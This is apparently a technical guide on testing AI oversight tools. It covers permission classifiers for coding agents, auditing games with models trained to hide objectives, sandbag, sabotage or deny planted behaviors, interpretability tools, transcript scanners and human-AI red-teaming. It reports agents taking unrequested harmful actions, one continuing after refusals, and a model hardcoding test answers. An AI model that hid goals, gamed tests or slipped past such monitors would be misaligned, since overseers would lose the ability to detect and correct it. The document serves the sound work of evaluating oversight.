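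Anthropic's other results on screening are encouraging but harder to interpret. Among sessions flagged by its safety monitoring, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a severe harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the classifier. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and a model graded the harm. In the earlier article, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone too far. With so few cases, the true rate could be between about 9% and 30%. Some of the 52 were in the sample because an employee had refused them, so the sample probably overrepresents dangers that people can spot. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test on deliberately ambiguous tasks, found a considerably higher miss rate.

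Blocking one action may not prevent the harm, because agents look for another way to finish the task. One practitioner in *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and carried on. The practitioner couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the refusals. A test should therefore record whether the files survived, as well as which button the user pressed.

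Screening also makes manual approval harder when it resumes. Claude Code returns to manual approval after the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session. The user, who may not have seen a prompt for weeks, then has to judge commands from an agent that has repeatedly tried actions the classifier blocked as unsafe. Developers should test these prompts separately, with people who have relied on the screening for at least that long.

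## Testing whether interpretability tools help an auditor

Approval prompts and transcripts show what an agent does in one task. An auditor may also need to know how a model tends to behave in situations nobody has tried, such as whether it slants its advice on one political subject. Asking the model won't help if it was trained to deny the tendency. Interpretability tools provide evidence from the model's internal computations, but the auditor still has to draw the right conclusion from it.

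### How an auditing game works

Researchers test this with an auditing game, in which the planted fault is a behavior. One group trains the behavior into a model, usually trains the model to deny it, and checks that the training worked. Auditors who don't know what the behavior is then investigate the model with a given set of tools and report what they think it is. Someone compares their report with the behavior that was trained in. A tool's "uplift" is how much more often auditors succeed with it than without it.

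Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, ran a game in which four human teams tried to find a model's hidden objective. They had trained the model to do whatever its reward model (the software that scores answers during training) wrongly favored, such as adding chocolate to recipes, and to conceal this objective. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found the objective. The fourth team, which could only send the model messages, did not.

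The game showed that skilled people can uncover a hidden objective if they have enough access. It couldn't show how much the interpretability tools contributed, because the successful teams could also search the training data. There were also only four teams, so if one was going to fail whatever its access, there was a one-in-four chance that it would be the team with the least access.

Auditing games with human auditors are hard to repeat because anyone who has learned the answer can't play again. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a game in which auditors look for models that deliberately do badly on tests. A single team examined ten models, too few to estimate detection rates. The researchers also warn that a method that picks out the right models in hindsight might not have worked before the auditors knew the answer.

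### Fifty-six models and an automated auditor

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) replaced the human auditors with an AI agent, which can start every audit without any memory of the last. The researchers made 56 models by training each of 14 behaviors into Llama 3.3 70B in four ways. The behaviors included flattering the user and favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Half the models learned their behavior from example conversations and half from invented documents that described the model as behaving that way. The researchers then trained the models to deny their behavior, using a milder or a stronger method. After the stronger one, the models admitted to their behavior in response to only 1% to 2% of test prompts.

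The agent audited every model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. The basic set let it chat with the model, and the other 12 each gave it something more. After each audit, the agent listed up to ten guesses, and a language model judged whether any of them was right.

| Tool | What the agent receives | Success compared with chat alone |
|---|---|---|
| User sampling, with a second model writing varied prompts | Messages that the audited model writes when made to play the user | Above 50%, against about 37% |
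| Text completion, with a second model writing varied prompts | Continuations of raw text outside a chat | Above 50%, against about 37% |
| Activation oracle | Another model's description of the audited model's activations (the numbers it computes internally) | Better on 8 of 14 behaviors |
| Petri | Summaries of test conversations run by another auditing program | 5 percentage points lower |
| Honesty steering | Answers the model gives while the tool pushes its activations toward honesty | 11 percentage points lower |

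The first two rows cover all 56 models. The other rows cover only the models that learned from documents and had the milder training in denial. The last two rows come from a later revision of the paper.

The best tools overall were therefore ways of prompting the model, which need no knowledge of its internals. The interpretability tools helped with some behaviors. For example, one model expressed skepticism about AI regulation whenever a conversation turned to specific laws. The agent found this in 1 of 16 audits by chatting, in 14 of 16 with the activation oracle, and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into labeled features. But it also found the behavior in 15 of 16 audits with each of two prompting tools, so an auditor who already had those would have gained little from looking inside the model.

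Another model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. None of the interpretability tools helped the agent discover this behavior. User sampling helped in 14 or 15 of 16 audits, depending on how the model had been trained, because the model kept generating users who said they worked at Anthropic.

How the researchers trained the models mattered as much as the tools did. The average success rate across the tools ranged from 51% on the easiest type of model to 22% on the hardest. On the hardest type, nine of the 12 tools did worse than just chatting with the model. A vendor that tested its tool only on the easiest type could report a large benefit that disappears on the others.

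All 56 models had a planted behavior, so AuditBench doesn't measure how often an agent would raise false alarms about a sound model, which would be a nuisance in practice. An agent also gets ten guesses, so it can be wrong nine times and still score a success. Each set of tools was tested in 896 audits (56 × 16), which is enough to measure success on these models precisely, but the 14 behaviors tested are a small sample of what could go wrong with a model.

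Sheshadri and colleagues also found an unintended fault in the test models. A mistake in the data for the stronger training caused some models to continue past their answer and write the user's next message. The problem appeared in about a fifth of the audit transcripts. The researchers corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated the experiments. An auditor who reported the invented messages would have found a real fault but scored nothing for it, so testers should look for accidental faults before the game starts.

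### Why good evidence didn't lead to a correct finding

The researchers also tested the tools without the agent. They told a language model what the hidden behavior was, gave it each tool's output, and asked whether the output was strong evidence of that behavior. Several tools that did well on this test did not improve the agent's results, and the researchers offer three explanations.

The first is underuse. The agent never used the plain text-completion tool in two thirds of the audits where it was available. With this version, the agent succeeded only about 15% of the time on behaviors that the version with automatic prompts reliably exposed. Having a second model write the prompts helped because the agent no longer had to think of good ones or keep going back to the tool.

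The second is noise. Under honesty steering, models often made false confessions of misbehavior, and the agent wasted time investigating them. Petri's summaries drew the agent's attention to the wrong things. An agent that read them sent the audited model only about a third as many messages as one without them, and in half of these audits it used messages to test ideas from Petri, such as whether the model was trying to preserve itself. The agent then missed behaviors it would normally have found by chatting with the model.

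The third is failure to turn evidence into a hypothesis. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test answers. The sparse autoencoder picked out features about the input and output formats of programming contests, which was a good clue, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding and never gave the model an impossible problem. In another case, Petri's summaries plainly described a model that grew more enthusiastic as a conversation went on, but the agent reported that the model was flattering the user.

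People could fail in all three ways too. The gap between the two tests explains why demonstrations of interpretability tools can be convincing. An audience that already knows the fault can see at once that a feature about programming contests is relevant, but an auditor has to pick it out of a long list without knowing what to look for.

The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect the gap may narrow as agents improve.

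### Explaining behavior that nobody planted

Planted behaviors may make interpretability tools look better than they are, because training a model on one narrow behavior leaves traces in its activations that ordinary faults often lack. An auditor can therefore look for concepts that are active but unrelated to the conversation.

In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested the tools on behavior that nobody had planted. They ran models on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and had an AI agent look for odd responses and investigate the causes by editing the prompts. In one conversation, Gemma 3 27B had to explain a program that contained a function called `randomNum(max, min)`. It claimed that `randomNum(10, 2)` gives numbers from 2 to 9, but the code gives 2 to 11. Gemma made this mistake in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of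 30 after the agent renamed `max` and `min` to `a` and `b`, so the names had probably misled it.

Each experiment of this kind became a test question. A second agent, the predictor, read the original transcript and estimated the probability that a particular edit would substantially change the behavior. Some predictors could also use an interpretability tool up to five times. The score in the table below is the chance that a predictor gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen edit that changed the behavior substantially than to one that didn't. Guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect predictor scores 1.

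| What the predictor had | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.819 | 0.793 | 0.814 |
| Transcript and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.784 | 0.810 |
| Transcript and natural-language autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.654 | 0.808 |
| Transcript and sparse autoencoder | 0.809 | 0.746 | 0.812 |

A natural-language autoencoder describes in words the activations at points the predictor chooses. No tool helped any of the three predictors do better than with the transcript alone, and two of the tools made Gemini's predictions clearly worse. The scores come from 1,294 questions about Gemma, and the result was the same for a second audited model, Qwen3-8B. Rewriting the instructions did not make the tools more useful, and neither did having another AI model search overnight for better settings.

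The tools did affect the predictors' answers. With the natural-language autoencoder, Opus correctly recognized 63% of the edits that mattered, down from 73% without it, and wrongly expected an effect from 19% of the edits that didn't matter, down from 26%. The tool mainly made Opus more likely to answer "no effect". A tester who looked only at the hit rate would have mistaken this for a loss of ability.

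The tool sometimes distracted the predictor from an obvious clue. In an earlier run, a user asked what goals people set on the streaming site Twitch, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc" that the user had never mentioned. The name appeared once in the prompt, as a default setting for an unrelated function, and Gemma had copied it from there. The predictor that read only the transcript gave slightly better than even odds that changing the default would matter. The predictor with the tool read descriptions of famous streamers, concluded that Gemma had come up with a celebrity's name on its own, and wrongly predicted that the change would not matter.

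Predicting the effect of an edit required knowing that one thing caused another, and the tools' output almost never included this. A language model checked the natural-language autoencoder's output for 479 edits that mattered and found the cause stated explicitly for three of them. Most of the information the tool provided was already visible in the transcript.

Anthropic published the study as a paper and as a page on its website. Both describe the same experiments, so they count as one piece of evidence. Some of the researchers had helped develop the activation oracle and the natural-language autoencoder, so they had little reason to understate what the tools could do.

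The result is limited because the behaviors were mostly simple mistakes and odd choices, and the predictors could only read activations, not change them. An auditor who can run a model can also try the edit, as the researchers did to get their answers. Developers use interpretability tools for harder questions that nobody can check this way, such as whether a model behaved well because it had recognized a test. Karvonen and colleagues still regard the failure on simple, checkable questions as a bad sign for the harder ones, and they recommend treating causal claims based on such tools as only suggestive.

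They also point out that most of the interpretability case studies in Anthropic's published model reports don't include what someone would have concluded from the transcript alone. Some of the tools' apparent discoveries can often be guessed without the tools. The researchers took four published cases in which the natural-language autoencoder had suggested a cause, described only the behavior to two older Claude models, and asked for their five best guesses at the cause. For every case, the right cause was among the first three guesses at least 60% of the time. A test of whether a tool gives auditors good ideas therefore needs a comparison group that guesses without it.

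### Studies of human users

People had trouble using interpretability tools before there were such tools for language models. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) observed 11 data scientists and surveyed 197 more about two tools that show how much each input, such as a person's age, contributes to a model's prediction. Many of them trusted the tools too much or misused them, and few could accurately describe what the charts showed. The participants built models for a living, so general technical skill wasn't enough to make the output clear. However, the tools were designed for simpler models than today's language models, and we can't infer from the study how often a trained auditor would misread an activation oracle.

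More recent studies tend to measure how people feel about a tool or what they learn from it. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (Eidt and Feldhus, 2026) describes a website that displays three kinds of interpretability analysis and has an AI model explain the charts in plain language. Eighteen computer science undergraduates used it for about an hour, rated its pages, and answered three multiple-choice questions on each. Even beginners got 95% of the questions right, and the correlation between experience and score was not statistically significant. Eidt and Feldhus suggest that the explanations helped beginners catch up.

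The questions may have been too easy for experience to make a difference. The measured correlation with experience was 0.30, but with 18 people, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.2 to 0.7, so a large effect is possible. The study also reports no scores for people who saw the charts without the explanations, and participants often asked the facilitator for help, which an auditor working alone couldn't do.

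The study didn't ask anyone to find faults, but the website already contained some. The researchers' automated check compared the statements in the AI-written explanations with the underlying data, and 39 of 667 failed. A follow-up study could measure overreliance on the explanations by confirming that some of these statements are wrong, hiding the check results, and counting how many readers notice that the explanation contradicts the chart.

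*PatchLens* (2026) has a stronger design for measuring what people learn. It randomly assigns non-experts to one of two interactive tools for learning how language models work, tests their understanding, and compares the results with how much they thought they understood. This comparison is useful for auditors too, because someone who overestimates their understanding is unlikely to ask for a second opinion. But a person can understand how a model generates text and still not know where to look for a hidden behavior.

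Novices aren't the main intended users of these tools. *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (Huang, Yeh et al., 2026) lists 11 existing interpretability interfaces and classifies only three as designed for the general public. Auditors and safety researchers are the main users of the other eight, so they are the people to recruit.

### When an agent's result applies to people

AuditBench and the prediction study both used AI agents as the auditors. If an agent will do the real audits, the studies tested the right kind of user, though the results apply only to the agent tested and may be out of date when the next model appears. If a person will do them, the agent is a stand-in, and simulated participants have often failed to make the same mistakes as people.

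How well an agent's failure predicts a person's depends on why the agent failed. If the tool's output doesn't contain the answer, a person can't find it there either. That seems to be the main problem in the prediction study. Adding the natural-language autoencoder's vaguer hints to the prediction from the transcript improved the prediction's score by only 0.001. A person reading the same output would probably gain little, unless people can see a pattern that the language model missed.

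If the output contained the answer and the agent overlooked it, a person might do better. A human auditor with a programming background might see the features about contests and think of trying an impossible problem. An auditor whose reputation depends on the result may also be less likely to go the whole audit without opening a useful tool. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* concluded in late 2025 that detection was "still best performed by humans". This was a judgement rather than a measured comparison, and agents have improved a great deal since.

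An agent's success with a tool may also not carry over to people, because agents can read far more. In the prediction study, the predictor could consult the sparse autoencoder five times per question, and each consultation could return 15 feature labels at each of 32 points in the text, for a total of up to 2,400 labels. Even if an agent had done well with this tool, a person would need a much shorter display, which might leave out the label that mattered.

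### A trial with human auditors

Giving people and AI agents the same models, tools and limits would directly test whether the tools that help agents most also help people most. Bricken and colleagues did part of this in 2025 when they had AI agents audit the model that the four human teams had investigated, but one model isn't enough to answer the question.

Researchers use agents because human trials take so much time. Suppose auditors succeed 37% of the time by chatting with the model, and a tool raises this to 50%, roughly what the best tools did for the agent in AuditBench. By the sample-size formula used for the payment screens, detecting that rise would take 227 audits with the tool and 227 without. At a day per audit, that is 454 working days.

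A smaller trial could begin with cases where the agents' results were extreme. On the model that was skeptical of regulation, the agent succeeded 14 times in 16 with the activation oracle and once in 16 without it. If the oracle helped people as much, a trial with ten auditors in each group would have more than a 95% chance of detecting the difference. If auditors with the oracle did no better than those without it, the agent's success would be a poor guide to people's, at least for that tool and behavior. The trial could also include the model that cheated on programming problems, where the agent had good evidence but missed it. If people given the same features found the cheating, the agent trials would have underestimated the tool.

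Auditors with and without the tool should have the same amount of time, and both groups should be able to chat with the model and read its transcripts. Otherwise the researchers can't tell whether a difference in results comes from the tool or from the extra time or access. Each auditor can work on several models, with the tool for some and without it for others, but should see each model only once. The researchers should ask each auditor for one main finding instead of ten guesses and record which evidence the auditor opened, as in a transcript test.

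Some of the models should have no planted behavior, so that the researchers can measure false alarms. These models need a similar amount of extra training on harmless material. Otherwise, auditors might learn to recognize the side effects of training, and their results would be weak evidence of how well they could audit a model whose fault arose by accident. It would also help to include an old version of the company's own model with a real fault that the developers have since found and fixed, because that fault was not planted. None of the auditors should have heard about it.

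## Testing AI assistants that work alongside human auditors

An AI assistant can also work beside a human auditor instead of replacing one. It might propose tests, search transcripts, flag possible failures, draft the report or combine the findings of many audits. The auditor then does less searching and writing, but has to judge the assistant's work. Testers need to know whether the two together find more than either would alone, and what the auditor does when the assistant is wrong.

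### Searching transcripts with Docent and Scout

Docent and Inspect Scout both help people who have more transcripts than they can read. Transluce's *Welcome to Docent* describes Docent as a program that analyzes an agent's transcripts after a test and identifies which failures, or faults in the test itself, are causing the results. Transluce says that Docent helped align Claude 4 and find out why results differed between two versions of Codex.

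With Scout, the auditor writes a "scanner" that reads each transcript and answers a specific question about it. UK AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* gives example questions, such as whether the model refused the task or suspected it was being tested. Some scanners search for particular words, while others use a language model. According to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Scout*, Scout can process thousands of transcripts and compare a scanner's answers with human labels.

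Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, show how this works. Models had done unexpectedly badly on a set of hacking exercises, and the researchers suspected that some were refusing to take part. Their first scanner looked for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry", but it missed refusals in other words. They then had a language model sort each transcript into one of four categories, from no refusal to persistent refusal. On 400 transcripts that a researcher had labeled, the scanner chose the right category 99% of the time. On the simpler question of whether there was any refusal, it had an $F_1$ score of 0.998:

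$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{hits}}{2\times\text{hits}+\text{misses}+\text{false alarms}}$$

The scanner could score 0.998 on 400 transcripts only by making exactly one mistake and correctly identifying at least 200 refusals. That is an excellent result, but at most 200 transcripts contained no refusal, and false alarms can occur only on those. Even if the scanner raised no false alarms on 200 such transcripts, its true false-alarm rate could be nearly 2%. At a rate of 1%, a scanner looking for something that happens once in 1,000 transcripts would raise about ten false alarms for every real case.

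The paper names both GPT-5 and Sonnet 4 as the scanner's model, so it isn't clear which one produced the score. This matters because Dubois and colleagues advise retesting a scanner whenever the model changes. They also widened their definition of an indirect refusal after reviewing the results and compared the new version with the same labeled set, although new transcripts would have been a fairer test.

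Scout makes such comparisons easy, but auditors need to read the results carefully. Meridian Labs' *Validation* explains that Scout displays the percentage of transcripts on which the scanner matches the expected answer. When faults are rare, a scanner that never flags anything will score well. If a scanner returns several findings of one kind for a transcript, Scout accepts them when at least one matches, so a scanner can pass even if it also flags several innocent passages. Users can also label transcripts from the screen that displays the scanner's results, which makes it tempting to copy the scanner's answers. Dubois and colleagues recommend labeling transcripts without seeing those answers.

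These tests all evaluate the scanner, not the person using it. Transluce's introduction to Docent cites no user study, and the Scout paper reports none. Several of the Scout paper's authors work for the two organizations that built the tool. Before relying on either tool, a company should ask the tool's maker for an independent study of auditors using it, or run its own.

### Seventy-one students and a shopping chatbot

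Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) ran tests with people in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* Their system, Human-Agent Audit Collaboration, divides an audit among several assistants. A Scenario Generator suggests messages that might make a chatbot misbehave. When the conversation ends, a Detector flags possible failures and rates their severity, and a Report Generator drafts a report of three or four sentences. A Synthesizer later groups the reports for the staff responsible for the chatbot. The researchers left two decisions entirely to people: what to try next after reading the chatbot's replies, and which of the combined findings matter.

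The 71 auditors were all students on one university course, and most had never tried to break an AI system before. They tried to provoke a simulated shopping chatbot into failures such as unsafe advice or invented product details. Each student had 12 minutes with the first three assistants and 12 minutes without them, in an otherwise identical interface.

| | Without assistants | With assistants |
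|---|---|---|
| Messages sent to the chatbot | 248 | 310 |
| Messages counted as successful | 11 (4.4%) | 51 (16.5%) |
| Average success rate per auditor | 4.0% | 14.2% |
| Auditors with at least one success | 9 | 32 |
| Messages rated high or critical in severity | 35 (14%) | 133 (43%) |
| Attack strategies tried per auditor | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| Median length of a report | 16 words | 52 words |

The rise in the success rate is too large to attribute to chance. Thirty auditors did better with the assistants, six did worse, and 35 had no success with or without them.

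Park and colleagues also conclude that the assistants broadened what each auditor tried. Some of the increase probably came from auditors sending more messages, because they tried nearly as many strategies per message without the assistants (about 0.72) as with them (0.76). As a group, the auditors covered every strategy and every type of failure in both conditions.

The Scenario Generator's suggestions helped most when students had no ideas of their own. Twenty-four students said it led them to attacks they might not have thought of, but six said it made their own messages closer to its style. Thirty-three students used only its suggestions, while 21 never used any.

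### What counted as a success

A message counted as a "success" if the auditor concluded after it that the chatbot had failed. Nobody independently checked whether it had. The researchers used GPT-5.2 to identify the auditor's conclusion from their notes and final report, and told it to count ambiguous notes as successes. When auditors had the assistants, they submitted 150 of the 160 reports the assistants drafted unchanged, so in those cases GPT-5.2 was judging what the auditor thought partly from text written by another language model.

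The assistants could therefore have raised the success rate in two ways, by helping students provoke more failures or by leading them to call more replies failures. The second is hard to rule out, because even messages that students wrote themselves succeeded 12.9% of the time when the assistants were available and 4.4% of the time when they weren't. The students may have learned from the suggestions, as some said, but the Detector and the drafted report may also have changed how they judged the replies.

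The Detector's figures are hard to reconcile with the students' verdicts. It flagged a failure after 275 of the 310 messages, yet only 51 messages counted as successes. At least 224 of the flags were false alarms if the students were right, but if the Detector was right, the chatbot failed nearly nine times in ten and the students missed most of those failures.

The students nevertheless recorded the same type of failure as the Detector for 96% of the flagged messages, and the same severity for 81%. They rated 133 messages high or critical, so at least 82 of those messages didn't count as successes. Perhaps students left the Detector's labels in place even when they disagreed, or GPT-5.2 misread some of their reports. Either way, the 96% doesn't measure how often students were persuaded of something false.

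Accepting a draft unchanged is sensible if the draft is right, so to measure overreliance the researchers would have needed to know which drafts were wrong. One student admitted that with the assistants "i didn't spend much time actually thinking about it". Overreliance would be especially risky here because the assistants and the chatbot ran on the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the Detector might be wrong about the same things as the chatbot. Park and colleagues suggest that experts judge the conversations without knowing which involved the assistants, which would separate better attacks from more generous scoring.

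### The order of the two sessions

Thirty-five students began without the assistants and 36 began with them. As with the payment screens, this near-even split doesn't remove carry-over from one session to the next. A student who began with the assistants might remember their techniques and do better in the later session without them, which would make the assistants look less useful than they are. Another might lose interest once the help was gone, which would make the assistants look more useful than they are.

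The paper reports only the combined results. Comparing just the first sessions would avoid the problem, because no student had yet used the other version. That comparison would include 36 students with the assistants and 35 without, which might still be enough to show a difference as large as 14.2% against 4.0%. A team planning a similar study should publish the results for each order as well as the combined results.

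Students also had only twelve minutes, enough for about four messages each. Someone who needs ten minutes to think of a good attack will benefit more from suggestions under that limit than an auditor who has a week. The version they used was built mainly for single messages. The researchers added suggestions for longer conversations afterwards, so the results don't cover those suggestions.

### What practitioners wanted to know

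Four professional AI evaluators, all working at or with the same e-commerce platform, then spent about an hour each with the system. They tried an attack or two, read some of the students' reports, and wrote down what they would want to know. After that, they saw the dashboard that combines the findings. This order is worth copying because people who see a dashboard first may ask only the questions they can answer with it.

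The practitioners wanted to know what the audit had covered. A count of ten privacy failures means little without the number of privacy tests, and the dashboard includes unsuccessful attempts. One practitioner also asked who the auditors were. The practitioners had different priorities. One started with the most common type of failure, another started with the most severe, and a third would report privacy problems however rare they were. A test of the dashboard therefore has to specify whose decision it is meant to inform.

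They also wanted to repeat a successful attack after the developers had fixed the chatbot. This requires the exact messages and the versions of both the chatbot and the assistants. It also requires enough repetitions, because a chatbot doesn't always give the same answer. Suppose an attack works 20% of the time and the fix does nothing. Five repeats would all fail with probability $0.8^5$, or 33%, and the developers might wrongly conclude that they had solved the problem. It would take 14 repeats to bring that probability below 5%.

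Finally, the practitioners wanted someone to evaluate the assistants. They asked when the Scenario Generator's attack strategies had last been updated and worried that its suggestions would become too similar. "Our jobs are to manage the red teaming agents," one said. If auditors find fewer failures than in the previous audit, the chatbot may have improved, or the assistant may have become worse at finding them. Running the old and new assistants on the same stored conversations would help distinguish the two explanations.

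The Synthesizer needs the same scrutiny, because it labels every message by product, strategy and type of failure without anyone reviewing each label, and the paper gives no accuracy figure for it. The interviews recorded what four people said they wanted, so they can't show whether the dashboard would lead those people to fix the right problem.

### Help from other people

Auditors can also get ideas and second opinions from each other. For *WeAudit*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025) first watched 11 people look for harmful bias in an AI image generator. People often noticed more when they tested places, jobs or hobbies they knew well, but most didn't think to do this until the researchers suggested it. All 11 found it helpful to see two sets of images side by side. One participant asked for pictures of an African man and his car, suspected a bias, and checked by changing the country in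 the request.

WeAudit is a website where users compare images, look at what others have found, reflect on why an image might be harmful, and discuss and verify each other's reports. Forty-five people used it for three weeks to audit the image generator Stable Diffusion. Ten practitioners who reviewed the results found them insightful and could imagine using WeAudit in their own work.

Three weeks is a much better guide to ordinary use than 12 minutes, but the WeAudit study doesn't show how many more problems people found because of the tool. As Park and colleagues point out, it evaluated the system as a whole. The shopping study, by contrast, gave students the same structured steps in both sessions, so it measured what the AI assistants added to those steps but not how much the steps themselves helped.

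Other people's examples can narrow an auditor's thinking, as the Scenario Generator's suggestions did. But a group with varied experience is likely to offer more varied examples than one model that gives everyone its most typical ideas. A company deciding what to pay for could give half its auditors an AI assistant and half a human partner, then compare the confirmed faults each group finds for the same cost.

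### One auditor and five models

Anthropic audits its new models for signs of misaligned behavior before releasing them. In January 2026, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues tried a lighter version of that audit on five models (*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*). They had trained three of the models to sabotage the company's work, but not to hide the sabotage. The other two had no such training.

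The assistant was Petri, the auditing program whose summaries distracted the agent in AuditBench. It produced about 2,100 test conversations, scored each one, and wrote an overall summary for each model. Sam Bowman, a co-author who has a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs. He classified all five correctly, putting the chance of sabotage above 97% for the three saboteurs and below 50% for the other two.

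Petri's summaries and average scores singled out only one of the three saboteurs. Petri had found clear evidence against the other two and had nearly always marked individual conversations correctly, but that evidence was lost when it combined thousands of results, many of which contained other kinds of bad behavior. Bowman found the evidence by reading the highest-scoring conversations. He couldn't have read them all, since two hours would have allowed less than four seconds for each.

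This is good evidence that a person can correct a specific weakness in an assistant, but weak evidence about how reliable such audits are. Coin tosses would classify all five models correctly one time in 32. Three catches out of three are compatible with a true hit rate anywhere from 29% to 100%, and no false alarms on two models is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 84%. Even these ranges treat the five models as independent, although all were versions of the same model.

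The trial also had only one auditor, and his experience was unusual. Another auditor might have trusted the summaries, or read the same conversations and dismissed them. The trial had no comparison auditor working without Petri, so it can't show how much the program helped him.

How much he added to Petri's work also depends on the models in the comparison. The two innocent models behaved worse than the ones Anthropic releases. Treutlein and colleagues note that the average scores would have exposed all three saboteurs if the innocent models had behaved as well as released ones. He might also add less if Petri listed each model's ten most worrying conversations next to its averages, but that would be a new assistant and would need a new test. The researchers acknowledge that their results provide little evidence about models that try to avoid detection.

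### Separating the assistant's contribution from the person's

A full test compares a person alone, the assistant alone, the two together, and the two together when the assistant makes planted errors. The existing results each cover only part of this:

| | Person alone | Assistant alone | Both | Both, with planted errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students and the shopping chatbot | 4.0% success | No result | 14.2% success | No result |
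| Anthropic's five models | No result | 1 of 3 saboteurs | 3 of 3 saboteurs | No result |
| Scout's refusal scanner | No result | 99% of labels correct | No result | No result |

Suppose the invented payments company wants its auditors to use an assistant that flags suspicious transcripts. In a test on transcripts with known faults, auditors alone catch 50% of the faults, the assistant alone flags 70%, and the two together catch 72.5%. The auditors add only 2.5 percentage points to the assistant's result, though a vendor could truthfully advertise a rise from 50% to 72.5%.

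To see why, the company can split the combined result according to what the assistant did. Say the auditors accept 95% of its correct flags and catch 20% of the faults it missed:

$$0.70\times0.95+0.30\times0.20=0.725$$

If the auditors had kept every correct flag and searched the other transcripts as well as they do alone, they would have caught $0.70+0.30\times0.50$, or 85%, of the faults. They may have stopped looking where the assistant found nothing, or the faults it missed may have been harder for anyone to find.

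The company can test these explanations by planting errors in the assistant's output. It picks some faults that the assistant flagged correctly and removes the flags at random for some of the auditors. Because the removal is random, those faults are no harder than the rest. If auditors working alone catch half of them, but auditors using the assistant without those flags catch only 20%, the missing flags are making people less careful. By the sample-size formula used for the payment screens, detecting a difference that large would take 39 auditors in each group, with one such fault per auditor.

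The error has to suit the assistant's job:

| Job | Planted error | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Propose tests | No suggestions about one type of failure | Whether auditors test for it anyway |
| Search transcripts | A relevant transcript missing from the results | Whether auditors look beyond the results |
| Flag failures | One missing flag and one false flag | Whether auditors catch the fault and reject the false flag |
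| Draft the report | A wrong severity, or no mention of what the audit left out | Whether auditors correct the draft |
| Combine findings | A serious failure under the wrong heading | Whether practitioners still find and act on it |

The errors the company introduces should be rare enough that the assistant seems about as reliable as usual. If the company removed half the correct flags, the assistant would catch 35% of faults instead of 70%, and auditors would soon learn to ignore it. Showing each person one or two errors after a run of correct results is closer to real use. Even a few errors may make people warier, so the company still needs a separate group that sees the assistant's ordinary output.

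As in a trial of interpretability tools, every group needs the same material and time, including any time spent checking the assistant. Judges who don't know which group a report came from should decide whether its findings are right. Testing the assistant alone requires no participants, but the company should run it several times, since its answers may vary, and decide beforehand how to turn its output into a verdict. In Anthropic's trial, a rule based on average scores missed two saboteurs that a rule based on the worst conversations might have caught.

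## Setting a pass mark and deciding on release

A hit rate of 80% may be good enough for a tool that finds duplicate invoices but far too low for one that protects a power station. A team has to work out how many missed faults the tool's users can tolerate before it can use a test result to decide on release. Owotogbe and colleagues call the required level of performance an acceptance criterion. The team should set it before the test, because almost any result can look acceptable afterwards.

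Suppose the invented payments company wants to sell its AI agent and a transcript viewer to other firms. A clerk at each firm opens the agent's record of a payment, including the invoice and any emails, and either accepts the payment or holds it for a colleague to recheck.

### Working out the pass mark from the harm

A typical customer makes 1,000 payments a month, and about 10 of them have a fault that would cost the firm around $4,000. The customer's bank stops half of the bad payments that clerks let through. The company and its customers agree that they can accept one such loss a month. If $n$ is the number of faults, $s$ the share of missed faults that other safeguards stop, and $m$ the number of losses they will accept, the hit rate $h$ has to satisfy

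$$h\ge1-\frac{m}{n(1-s)}=1-\frac{1}{10\times0.5}=0.8$$

The pass mark is therefore 80%. If the bank stopped nothing, it would be 90%.

The 50% for the bank has to be measured on faults that clerks miss, because those may be harder for the bank to spot too. Anthropic's testers, for example, did worse on the dangerous commands that its classifier missed. Multiplying two separately measured miss rates could therefore overestimate the protection.

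The limit on false alarms depends on how much time the customer's staff have for rechecking. If each recheck takes 20 minutes and they can spare 36 hours a month, they can recheck 108 payments. At an 80% hit rate, about eight of those will be real faults, which leaves room for 100 false alarms among the 990 sound payments, or about 10%.

The company should also confirm that the review is worth its cost. Reading 1,000 records at two minutes each takes about 33 hours, and rechecking brings the total to about 69 hours, which costs $2,760 at $40 an hour. The clerks catch eight bad payments, but the bank would have stopped four of them anyway. At an average loss of $4,000 per payment, catching the other four saves about $16,000. If the average loss were $200, the review would save only $800, and the customer would do better to skip it.

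An average hit rate depends on the mix of faults, so the company should apply the pass mark to each serious kind of fault separately and raise it for faults that do more harm.

### How much a perfect score proves

Even if all 15 people in a test succeed, the tool may still fail nearly one user in five. If the true failure rate were 18%, all 15 would succeed about 5% of the time ($0.82^{15}\approx0.05$), so the test can rule out only failure rates above about 18% with 95% confidence.

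| Result | Highest failure rate still plausible (95% upper bound) |
|---|---|
| 15 of 15 succeed | 18% |
| 30 of 30 succeed | 10% |
| 59 of 59 succeed | 5% |
| 92 of 93 succeed | 5% |
| 299 of 299 succeed | 1% |

Showing with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of users fail takes 59 successes without a failure. If only 1% of users fail with a tool, this test will reject it 45% of the time. Testing 93 people and allowing one failure gives the same confidence and rejects that tool only 24% of the time.

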